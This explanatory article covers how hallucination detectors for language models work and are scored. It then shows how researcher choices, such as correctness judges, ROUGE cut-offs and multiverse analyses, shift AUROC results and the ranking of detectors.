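# How much hallucination detection results depend on analyst choices

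## What a hallucination detector is and how it is scored

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers call a false or unsupported answer a *hallucination*. A *hallucination detector* is any procedure that gives an answer a score meant to be higher when the answer is a hallucination. Someone running a question-answering service might use the score to withhold an answer or send it to a person for checking.

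To test a detector, researchers run it on questions with known answers and summarise the results in one number, usually the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen right one. Researchers must choose which questions to ask, how to word the prompt, how many answers to sample, which part of the network to measure, and who or what judges whether an answer is wrong. A complete set of these choices is called a *specification*. Every published result depends on its specification, and a different but equally defensible one may give a different result.

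### Hallucination and confabulation

People now use the word hallucination for nearly every kind of error. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on one kind, *confabulation*, which is an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with details that should not matter, such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D. OATML, an Oxford research group, suggests a simple test in the accompanying blog post of the same title, which is to ask again with another seed and see whether the answer changes.

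A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data may repeat it every time it is asked. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such consistent errors from their definition of confabulation, along with systematic failures of reasoning and falsehoods that training has rewarded, because different mechanisms produce them. Several detectors measure disagreement among repeated answers, so they miss errors that the model repeats consistently. Sebastian Farquhar said in a University of Oxford statement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

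Experiments rarely separate the two. In their main tests, Farquhar and colleagues count every wrong answer as a case to detect, whatever caused it, and they describe the resulting scores as a lower bound on how well their method finds confabulations. For *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had people label 1,908 sentences from Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. They marked 39.9% as entirely hallucinated, 33.1% as partly inaccurate and 27.0% as accurate, and the main test combines the first two groups. For *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on the same data, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini sort each response into correct, hallucination or abstention, and excluded the abstentions.

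### Scores from token probabilities

The cheapest detectors use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. Take an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, and let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gave to token number $t$, given the question and the tokens before it. The average negative log-probability is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(y) = -\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T}{T}$$

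and perplexity is $\exp(\mathrm{NLL})$. If the three tokens of an answer had probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average is 0.34 and the perplexity 1.41. A model with no clear continuation spreads its probability over many tokens, so whichever one it picks has a low probability and the perplexity rises.

*INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls the average itself perplexity, while Li and colleagues use its exponential. Both versions rank answers in the same order, so the choice doesn't affect AUROC. Manakul and colleagues tried a variant that can change the order. It scores an answer by its least likely token alone (here one with probability 0.5, for a score of 0.69), so that one doubtful date isn't averaged out by many high-probability words.

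Length-normalised entropy averages the same quantity over $K$ answers sampled from the model:

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k}\log p_{k,t}$$

where answer $k$ has $T_k$ tokens and $p_{k,t}$ is the probability of its token number $t$.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, derived it for ensembles of translation and speech-recognition models. Later work on hallucination applies it to a single language model. Every further token lowers the probability of the whole sequence, so dividing by $T_k$ keeps long answers from looking uncertain merely because they are long. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that dividing this way assumes uncertainty does not depend on length, which is sometimes roughly true and sometimes not. The formula that Li and colleagues give for the detector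 of this name does not include this division.

### Semantic entropy

A model may hesitate between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" without being uncertain about anything that matters. Token probabilities register that hesitation all the same. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to remove it, in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Sort them into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, that is, if the truth of either one guarantees the truth of the other.
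3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster $c$, and compute the entropy over clusters:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$$

In their worked example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Counted as three separate strings, the answers have an entropy of 0.94. The first two mean the same thing, so merging them into one cluster with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33.

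The detector relies on a model to judge which answers entail each other. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a comparatively small model trained on entailment problems. They checked it against 300 hand-labelled answers, and it was right in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead for sentence-length answers. They also report a case where the model being tested, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The clustering treated these as different answers, so semantic entropy flagged a confabulation even though the substance hardly varied.

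The two papers estimate the entropy differently. The 2023 version takes a plain average over the clusters found, $-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_i \log p(C_i \mid x)$. The 2024 version weights each cluster by its normalised probability. For the Paris and London clusters, the first formula gives 1.20 and the second 0.33. OATML reports much better results with the second estimator, though it describes the two as having the same expected value. A third, "discrete" version ignores token probabilities and uses the share of sampled answers in each cluster. For example, seven answers in one cluster and three in another give an entropy of 0.61.

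Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy without the clustering, across 30 combinations of task and model. P(True), a 2022 method that asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "True", averaged 0.698.

### Consistency checks and EigenScore

Commercial systems do not always reveal token probabilities. Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT for that case, on the reasoning that a model with a firm grasp of a fact will state it again when it writes a new response, whereas invented details will differ from one response to the next. They generated a main response at temperature 0 and 20 further samples at temperature 1 (temperature controls how freely a model departs from its most probable tokens). They then compared each sentence $r_i$ of the main response with each sample $S^n$. One version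 uses an entailment model:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}}$$

Here $z_c$ and $z_e$ are the entailment model's raw outputs for "sample $n$ contradicts the sentence" and "sample $n$ entails the sentence". The formula drops the model's third output, "neutral". This choice matters because a sample that never mentions the fact is neutral, but the formula still scores it using only the contradiction and entailment outputs.

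In another version, a language model judges whether the sample supports the sentence. A "no" counts as 1, a "yes" as 0 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average, so 14 "no" and 6 "yes" answers give a score of 0.7. Three other versions compare sentences using embedding similarity, multiple-choice questions or word frequencies.

SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence, but many evaluations need one score per answer, so the sentence scores have to be combined. Li and colleagues use the highest sentence score in their entailment version and the mean in their similarity version. A simpler consistency check, Lexical Similarity, averages the word overlap across all pairs of sampled answers. Low overlap is taken as a sign of possible hallucination.

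EigenScore also measures disagreement among samples, but inside the network. A language model processes text in successive stages called layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Chen and colleagues sample $K = 10$ answers and take one activation vector from each: the vector of the last token, in the middle layer. They subtract from each vector its own mean, form the $K \times K$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$ between answers, and compute

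$$E(x) = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$ and $\alpha = 0.001$ keeps the logarithm finite. Two answers are enough to see how it behaves. Scale the vectors so that each has variance 1. If the two are identical, the eigenvalues are 2.001 and 0.001, and the score is −3.11. If they are uncorrelated, both eigenvalues are 1.001 and the score is about 0. Agreement pushes eigenvalues towards zero and the score down.

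To counter answers that a model repeats with unwarranted confidence, the EigenScore paper also clips the top and bottom 0.2% of activations in the penultimate layer. In its experiments, EigenScore beat Lexical Similarity by up to 5.6 points of AUROC on CoQA and up to 8.9 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Perplexity did best on TriviaQA, where most answers were only one or two words.

### Probes

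A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict whether an answer or statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built one of the best known, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations). If $h^{(l)}(s)$ stands for the activations in layer $l$ as the model processes statement $s$, the probe computes

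$$p_{\text{true}}(s) = \sigma\big(f(h^{(l)}(s))\big)$$

where $f$ is a small neural network and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. The detector score is then $1 - p_{\text{true}}$.

Azaria and Mitchell trained separate probes on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 of two 32-layer models. They used true and false statements from six topics, training on five and testing on the sixth so that the probe could not simply learn the subject matter. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), their probe network had three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units.

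Researchers still use SAPLMA, with changes. *LUMOS* (2026) selects the language model layer with the highest AUROC on held-out development data. Li and colleagues use the model's last layer by default, and their classifier has two hidden layers.

What a researcher can run depends on access to the model:

| Detector | Several sampled answers | Token probabilities | Internal activations | Correctness labels for training |
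|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | no | yes | no | no |
| Length-normalised entropy | yes | yes | no | no |
| Semantic entropy | yes | yes, except the discrete version | no | no |
| SelfCheckGPT | yes | no | no | no |
| EigenScore | yes | no | yes | no |
| SAPLMA | no | no | yes | yes |

The last column concerns building the detector. Evaluating one takes correctness labels in every case.

### One question through the evaluation

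One question Farquhar and colleagues print is "Of which European country is 'fado' the national music?" The dataset's reference answer is "Portugal".

The researcher first chooses the dataset and the prompt. The prompt affects both the form of the answers and how many are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked models for "a single brief but complete sentence" in their main experiments and for the shortest possible phrase in others. They also withheld the background passages supplied with some datasets, because models given them made too few mistakes to study.

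The model then answers the question, using sampling settings the researcher chooses. Farquhar and colleagues drew one answer at temperature 0.1, to represent the model's best attempt, and ten more at temperature 1 for the detector. For the fado question, the repeated answers were worded almost identically. The answer under test in this example is "Fado is the national music of Portugal".

The researcher must also choose a *correctness judge* to label that answer right or wrong. A common one is ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The answer has seven words, including the single word in the reference. Precision is therefore 1/7 and recall is 1, which gives a combined score of 0.25. The researcher then needs a *label cut-off* to turn the score into a label. Kuhn and colleagues count an answer as right above 0.3, and Chen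 and colleagues above 0.5. Both would label this correct answer wrong, although the one-word answer "Portugal" would have scored 1. Farquhar and colleagues found overlap measures useless for full sentences for this reason, and had GPT-4 decide whether the answer and the reference mean the same. Human judges also disagree. Two annotators of the SelfCheckGPT sentences reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with 1 as the maximum) of 0.748 when labelling them factual or non-factual.

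The detector then scores the answer. If all ten samples fall into one cluster, the semantic entropy is 0, the lowest possible value. The researcher had to choose an entailment model and an estimator to compute this score. With a probe, the choices would instead have been a layer, a token position, a network and a training set.

The same steps, repeated over hundreds or thousands of questions, yield a list of scores and a list of labels, and the last choice is the metric that compares them. Published evaluations have settled these matters in different ways:

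| Evaluation | Samples per question | Temperature | An answer or sentence counts as wrong if | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | 10 | 0.5 | ROUGE-L is 0.3 or lower | AUROC |
| Manakul and colleagues | 20 | 1 | human readers find an inaccuracy in it | area under the precision–recall curve |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 | 0.5 | ROUGE-L is 0.5 or lower, or, in a second analysis, embedding similarity is 0.9 or lower | AUROC, correlation |
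| Farquhar and colleagues | 10 | 1 | GPT-4 finds that its meaning differs from the reference | AUROC, accuracy after rejecting doubtful answers |
| Li and colleagues | 5 | 1 | GPT-4o-mini labels it a hallucination | AUROC |

### AUROC by hand

Let $W$ be the set of wrong answers, $R$ the set of right ones and $s$ the detector score. AUROC is the share of all wrong–right pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score, with ties counting half:

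$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|W|\,|R|}\sum_{i \in W}\sum_{j \in R}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Big)$$

Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.4 scores higher than two of them but lower than the one at 0.6. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer scores higher, which is five out of six, or 0.83. A detector that scored at random would average 0.5, and a perfect one would reach 1. Kuhn and colleagues swap "correct" and "incorrect" when they define the measure, so taken literally, their definition would give a good uncertainty score an AUROC below 0.5.

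The AUROC depends on the labels as well as the scores. Suppose the answer scored 0.2 is the sentence about fado, and a word-overlap judge marks it wrong. The wrong answers now have scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and the right ones have 0.6 and 0.3. A wrong answer outscores a right one in three of the six pairs, so the AUROC drops to 0.5, although the detector's scores haven't changed. If the judge had instead changed the label of the answer scored 0.6 from right to wrong, the AUROC would have risen to 1. With thousands of answers, a single label hardly affects the AUROC, but a judge that routinely marks full sentences wrong changes many labels in the same direction.

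AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. To act on the scores, an operator also needs a *decision threshold*, the score above which the system flags an answer. With the original labels, a threshold of 0.5 flags the answers at 0.9 and 0.6, which catches one of the two wrong answers and raises one false alarm. A threshold of 0.35 catches both wrong answers, still with one false alarm, and the AUROC is 0.83 in both cases.

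## When a choice is arbitrary and when it changes the question

Psychologists developed most of the vocabulary for discussing how results depend on a researcher's choices while working through the problem in their own experiments. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for decisions such as whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine.

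"False-Positive Psychology" (Simmons et al., 2011) simulated experiments in which no effect existed and counted how often a researcher would find one anyway. A conventional significance test accepts a 5% risk of a false positive. If the researcher had two correlated outcome measures and could report either one or their average, the rate rose to 9.5%. Collecting ten more observations per condition when the first test was not significant gave 7.7%, optional adjustments for gender gave 11.7%, and the freedom to drop one of three conditions gave 12.6%. A researcher who used all four freedoms would find a "significant" effect in 60.7% of samples. The paper also showed the problem with real data. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and the analysis produced the impossible result that the Beatles song had made people nearly a year and a half younger,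 judging by their birth dates (p = 0.040).

Simmons and colleagues attribute researchers' convenient analysis choices to ambiguity and the wish for a result, not to malice. In about 30 psychology articles, they found that the rules for discarding reaction times as "too fast" included cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs is wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the desired result. Published detector evaluations use ROUGE-L cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5, so researchers have the same freedom to choose there.

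### Forking paths

This problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write a test as $T(y;\varphi)$, where $y$ is the data and $\varphi$ stands for all the analytic choices. A researcher who fixes $\varphi$ in advance avoids the problem, while one who tries many values and reports the best result is fishing. Gelman and Loken think most researchers run a single test but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently. They write this case as $T(y;\varphi(y))$.

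Suppose a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a maths test framed around health care, and Republicans on one framed around the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women may be more sensitive to context. Either analysis looks like a natural test of the original idea, and the researcher can truthfully say they ran only one.

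The same thing can happen with a detector. A researcher gets a disappointing AUROC, reads some of the answers, notices that ROUGE has marked correct sentences wrong, and switches to a language-model judge. The correction is sensible, but if the AUROC had been high, the researcher might never have read the answers and would have kept using ROUGE.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Steegen et al. (2016) proposed running all the reasonable analyses and reporting every result, which they called a *multiverse analysis*. They demonstrated it on a published claim that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single or in a relationship. The original researchers had to decide, among other things, which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman "dating or involved with only one partner" is single. In their first study, the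 choices they made gave p = 0.012. Steegen et al. found that 7 of the 120 consistent combinations of choices gave p below 0.05 in that study, and 88 of 210 combinations did in the second.

A grid of the second study's results showed that the definition of fertility and the coding of relationships mattered a great deal, while the rules for excluding participants hardly mattered. A clearer survey question about relationships would have removed the choice of how to code them and cut the two multiverses to 40 and 70 combinations. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data, stops the data from influencing the choices, but it doesn't remove them, and readers still see the result of only one combination.

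The number of combinations grows quickly. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, define a full multiverse as every combination of the available options, so that $d$ choices with $o_1, \dots, o_d$ options give

$$o_1 \times o_2 \times \dots \times o_d$$

specifications, less any that are impossible or inconsistent.

A *specification curve* graphs such a set. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, plot the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one. They include only specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate one another. For instance, they count taking the logarithm of $x+1$ and taking the logarithm of $x+1.1$ as one option.

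Their example is a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 specifications, the estimated effect ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Most estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 specifications supported the original finding. They then test the curve as a whole. They shuffle the names among the hurricanes, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and rerun all the specifications. After repeating this many times, they check whether the real curve is unusual compared with the shuffled ones.

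### Three kinds of choice

Both methods depend on deciding which options are reasonable. Steegen et al. recognise that when one option is clearly the most appropriate, variation across the others is uninformative, but they give little guidance on how to tell when this is the case. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) classify choices by whether the options measure the same thing equally well, estimate the same effect, and do so with similar precision. A choice is arbitrary, or Type E (equivalence), if the options meet all three criteria. It is Type N (nonequivalence) if there is good reason to think they don't, and Type U (uncertainty) if nobody knows.

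Type N includes choices where one option is worse than another and choices where the options answer different questions. Detector research needs to treat these two cases differently, so together with Type E there are three kinds of choice. An example from detection illustrates each.

**Interchangeable options.** Suppose two language models are available as correctness judges, and researchers have checked both against human labels. For each judge, 10% of the answers it labels wrong are in fact right, and 10% of those it labels right are in fact wrong. Write these two error rates as $a$ and $b$, and let $A$ be the AUROC the detector would have with perfect labels. If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, the expected AUROC is

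$$A' = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(1 - a - b)$$

With $A = 0.80$, both judges give an expected AUROC of 0.74. They will make their mistakes on different answers, so one might yield 0.73 and the other 0.75 on a given set of questions. There is no reason to prefer either figure, so a multiverse should contain both. But judges with equal error rates have different expected AUROCs if one errs mainly on long answers and the detector's score also rises with length.

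Sometimes one option is better, as with the choice of how to label answers as hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares human labels with those from ROUGE, at the usual cut-off of 0.3, and from a language-model judge. The test used 200 answers by a Mistral model to questions from NQ-Open, a question-answering dataset. The answers were chosen to include many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. ROUGE was usually right when it labelled an answer a hallucination, but it missed many hallucinations. The judge caught far more and agreed better with people. Because of how the answers were chosen, the test is more useful for comparing the two methods than for estimating how often either errs on ordinary answers.

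Word overlap can miss an error. If the reference is "1 October 1998" and the model answers "1 October 1989", two of the three words match. ROUGE-L is then 0.67, which is high enough to count as correct under both common cut-offs.

In the formula above, raising a judge's error rates from 10% to 25% would lower the expected AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65. ROUGE's real mistakes may be related to a detector's scores, however, so using ROUGE can also raise the AUROC. A researcher who knows that one judge is better should use it rather than average the two judges' results. ROUGE results are still useful for comparison with older papers if the researcher reports them separately.

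**The options measure different things.** Choosing between short trivia questions and summaries that a model writes from retrieved documents changes what counts as a hallucination. For trivia, it is usually an answer that disagrees with the reference. For a summary, it is a statement that the documents do not support, so a true fact counts if it appears nowhere in the documents, while an error repeated from them does not. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.65 on summaries, the average of 0.75 does not describe its performance on either task.

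Whether switching datasets changes the question depends on the claim being tested. If someone claims only that a detector works on short factual answers, a poor result on summaries does not count against that claim. If they claim it detects hallucinations in general, both datasets test the claim, and the poor result counts against it.

The spread of results measures arbitrariness only when the options are interchangeable, meaning that they share the same expected value and their results differ only by chance. When the options differ in quality or in what they measure, the spread also depends on how many poor or irrelevant options the researcher included, so adding five bad judges to a multiverse analysis would make almost any detector look fragile.

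Del Giudice and Gangestad show how quickly the share of fully justified specifications shrinks when an analysis includes inferior options. Five choices with two options each give 32 specifications. If one option is better for each choice, only one specification in 32, or 3%, is fully justified. With three options per choice, the share is 0.4%.

They also simulated a study of 300 people in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression. A mechanical multiverse of 1,216 specifications gave a median effect of 0.01, with estimates from −0.16 to 0.25. They then kept only the specifications they could justify. One choice remained uncertain, because fatigue might be a result of both inflammation and depression or a step between them, and they could not tell which from the data. They ran six specifications for each possibility. The set that matched how they had generated the data gave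 effects between 0.14 and 0.16, slightly low because the measures of inflammation were imperfect. The other set gave effects between −0.04 and 0.01.

Researchers may dismiss inconvenient specifications as inferior, so Del Giudice and Gangestad say they must justify each classification with evidence or theory, without using the result of interest. Steegen et al. lean towards including every plausible option, even if some seem better than others. For correctness judges, this dispute is often easy to settle. When nobody has checked two judges on a new dataset, the choice between them is Type U, and the researcher should report both results separately. Human labels for a few hundred answers may then show which judge is better, without anyone looking at the detector's AUROC.

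### What picking the best result adds

Even when all the options are interchangeable, a researcher who runs several and reports the highest AUROC will overstate the detector's performance. Suppose $n$ specifications have the same true AUROC, $\mu$, and each measured value has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, the best result is on average

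$$\mathrm{E}[\text{best}] = \mu + m_n\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $m_n$ is the expected largest value among $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.07 for 32. With $\sigma = 0.02$ and independent errors, the best of ten therefore adds about 0.03 and the best of 32 about 0.04. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.75 would appear to have 0.78 or 0.79.

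| Specifications tried | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 32 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.016 |

In practice the errors are usually correlated, because the specifications share many questions and answers. An unusually easy set of questions raises all the results together and gives none an advantage.

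These amounts are large enough to matter for some published comparisons. EigenScore's largest reported lead over Lexical Similarity on CoQA was 0.056, and semantic entropy's average lead over entropy without clustering was 0.099. A search over 32 specifications with independent errors could produce most of EigenScore's lead but less than half of semantic entropy's. This compares only sizes and is not evidence that either team searched this way.

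The solution is to choose the specification on one set of questions and measure its AUROC on another, as careful researchers do when they pick the best layer for a probe. The chosen specification's advantage disappears on the new questions if the specifications are equivalent, and partly remains if one is better.

### A multiverse from software engineering

*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (Cassee and Feldt, 2025) reports a full multiverse analysis of a study that Cassee co-wrote. The original study followed 685 GitHub projects before and after they adopted continuous integration, in which software automatically builds and tests each code change. It concluded that a year after adoption, developers wrote fewer comments when reviewing each other's code but made as many changes as before.

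Cassee and Feldt varied nine decisions, including the number and length of the time periods, how much data to drop around the date of adoption, whether to use means or medians, and how to round numbers. This gave 3,072 specifications. Each required four statistical models, one for each original hypothesis, so they fitted 12,288 models. A specification matched the original study only if three estimates in each of the four models had the same sign and statistical significance as in that study.

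Six specifications (0.2%) matched the original results. In about a third of the rest, at least one original claim lost its support; in another third, at least one result contradicted the original; and in the remaining third, at least one model could not be fitted. The length of the time periods had the most influence. Changing it alone altered the overall outcome in 86.3% of cases, whereas changing the rounding did so in 2%.

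The 0.2% figure makes the original finding look weaker than the evidence warrants, partly because the matching rule was strict. Each of the two hypotheses about comments, on its own, matched in about 20% of specifications. Oddly, all six full matches used 45-day periods, although the original study used 30-day periods. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from differences between the original analysis and the re-run rather than from the nine decisions.

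Not all 3,072 specifications are clearly interchangeable, either. The shortest time window, 12 periods of 7 days, covers six weeks on either side of adoption, while the longest, 36 periods of 45 days, covers more than two years. Effects over such different spans are arguably different effects, and the original claim was about one year. Cassee and Feldt left out choices such as which control variables to use because different theories might justify different answers, but the same objection applies to some of the time windows they kept.

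Agreement can be much higher when independent analysts choose their own methods. Rewolinski and colleagues cite a project by Aczel and colleagues in which analysts reanalysed 100 published social science findings, each at least five times. Of these reanalyses, 34% closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or the opposite one. The two projects defined a match differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But analysts choose combinations that make sense to them, while a multiverse gives every listed combination the same weight.

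## How the correctness judge changes the result

In the five-answer example, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 1 when the judge wrongly rejected the right answer that had a score of 0.6. The detector had not improved. It had scored that answer too high, and the judge's mistake matched its own.

A judge's errors can raise or lower a detector's AUROC if they are correlated with the detector's scores. Errors unrelated to the scores always move the AUROC towards 0.5.

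### Errors unrelated to the detector's scores

Let $q_W$ be the share of "wrong" labels that are accurate and $q_R$ the share of "right" labels that are accurate. (In the earlier formula for two equally good judges, $q_W = 1-a$ and $q_R = 1-b$.) Let $A$ be the AUROC with perfect labels. Assume that among truly wrong answers, and likewise among truly right ones, the detector's score says nothing about which of them the judge mislabels. Now draw one answer labelled wrong and one labelled right. There are four possibilities:

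| The answer labelled wrong is really | The answer labelled right is really | Probability | Chance that the first has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | $q_W q_R$ | $A$ |
| wrong | wrong | $q_W(1-q_R)$ | 0.5 |
| right | right | $(1-q_W)q_R$ | 0.5 |
| right | wrong | $(1-q_W)(1-q_R)$ | $1-A$ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the earlier formula in this notation:

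$$A' = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(q_W + q_R - 1)$$

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) derive a simpler version in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. If each label flips with probability $p$, then $A' = A(1-2p) + p$, or equivalently $0.5 + (A-0.5)(1-2p)$. This is the general formula with $q_W = q_R = 1-p$, and it holds when half the answers are wrong, an assumption they state in their appendix.

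When wrong answers are rare, the same flip rate does more damage, because the many right answers supply most of the "wrong" labels. If a share $\pi$ of the answers is truly wrong, then

$$q_W = \frac{\pi(1-p)}{\pi(1-p) + (1-\pi)p}, \qquad q_R = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-p)}{(1-\pi)(1-p) + \pi p}$$

For a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 and a judge that flips 10% of labels, this gives:

| Answers that are truly wrong | Accurate "wrong" labels | Accurate "right" labels | Expected AUROC |
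|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.74 |
| 20% | 69% | 97% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 50% | 99% | 0.65 |
| 5% | 32% | 99% | 0.59 |

The lower rows are realistic, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered 94% of the SQuAD questions correctly in the experiments by Ielanskyi and colleagues. As models improve, an evaluation on the same questions needs a more accurate judge to give the same AUROC.

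Random errors shrink every detector's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. The expected ranking stays the same as long as $q_W + q_R$ is above 1, but the gaps between detectors get smaller. With 10% of answers wrong and 10% of labels flipped, a true lead of 0.05 becomes 0.02, which chance differences between questions can easily obscure.

### Errors that follow the detector's scores

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) examines what happens when the judge's errors are not independent of the detector's scores. If the judge tends to wrongly mark answers as correct when the detector gives them low scores, and as incorrect when it gives them high scores, the measured AUROC is too high. If the errors follow the opposite pattern, it is too low. The distortion differs between detectors, so it can change their ranking.

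This can happen without either procedure using the other's output, as long as the same property of the answer affects both. Santilli and colleagues suggest unusual vocabulary as one such property. A rare word has a low token probability, which raises perplexity, and is less likely to appear in the reference, which lowers word overlap. A correct answer containing such a word then gets a high detector score and a "wrong" label. Answer length can also affect both procedures, and its effect is larger.

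The formula for random errors implies that they can't move an AUROC further from 0.5. So if a less accurate judge gives a detector a clearly higher AUROC than a more accurate judge does, the less accurate judge's errors must be related to the detector's scores.

### ROUGE against a language-model judge

*The Illusion of Progress* makes this comparison on a large scale. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. They labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini. They then computed each detector's AUROC under both sets of labels, using the same answers and detector scores. In the table, the first number in each cell uses the ROUGE labels and the second uses the GPT-4o-mini labels.

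| Model | Detector | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Perplexity | 0.709 → 0.700 | 0.703 → 0.687 | 0.733 → 0.789 |
| Llama | Length-normalised entropy | 0.521 → 0.605 | 0.558 → 0.611 | 0.563 → 0.636 |
| Llama | Semantic entropy | 0.778 → 0.742 | 0.707 → 0.705 | 0.769 → 0.832 |
| Llama | EigenScore | 0.816 → 0.686 | 0.720 → 0.638 | 0.752 → 0.734 |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 0.852 → 0.584 | 0.516 → 0.500 | 0.843 → 0.627 |
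| Mistral | Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 → 0.645 | 0.734 → 0.657 | 0.586 → 0.596 |
| Mistral | Semantic entropy | 0.836 → 0.729 | 0.784 → 0.701 | 0.726 → 0.707 |
| Mistral | EigenScore | 0.873 → 0.669 | 0.803 → 0.648 | 0.775 → 0.652 |

The AUROC fell in 18 of the 24 cases, and the size of the change varied widely. EigenScore's AUROC fell by 0.20 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers and by 0.02 on Llama's TriviaQA answers. Semantic entropy's AUROC changed less, and it rose by 0.06 on Llama's TriviaQA answers. For Mistral, the AUROCs under the two judges had a correlation of only 0.55 across detectors and datasets. Changing the judge therefore also changes the ranking of the detectors, and on average EigenScore loses its lead over semantic entropy for both models.

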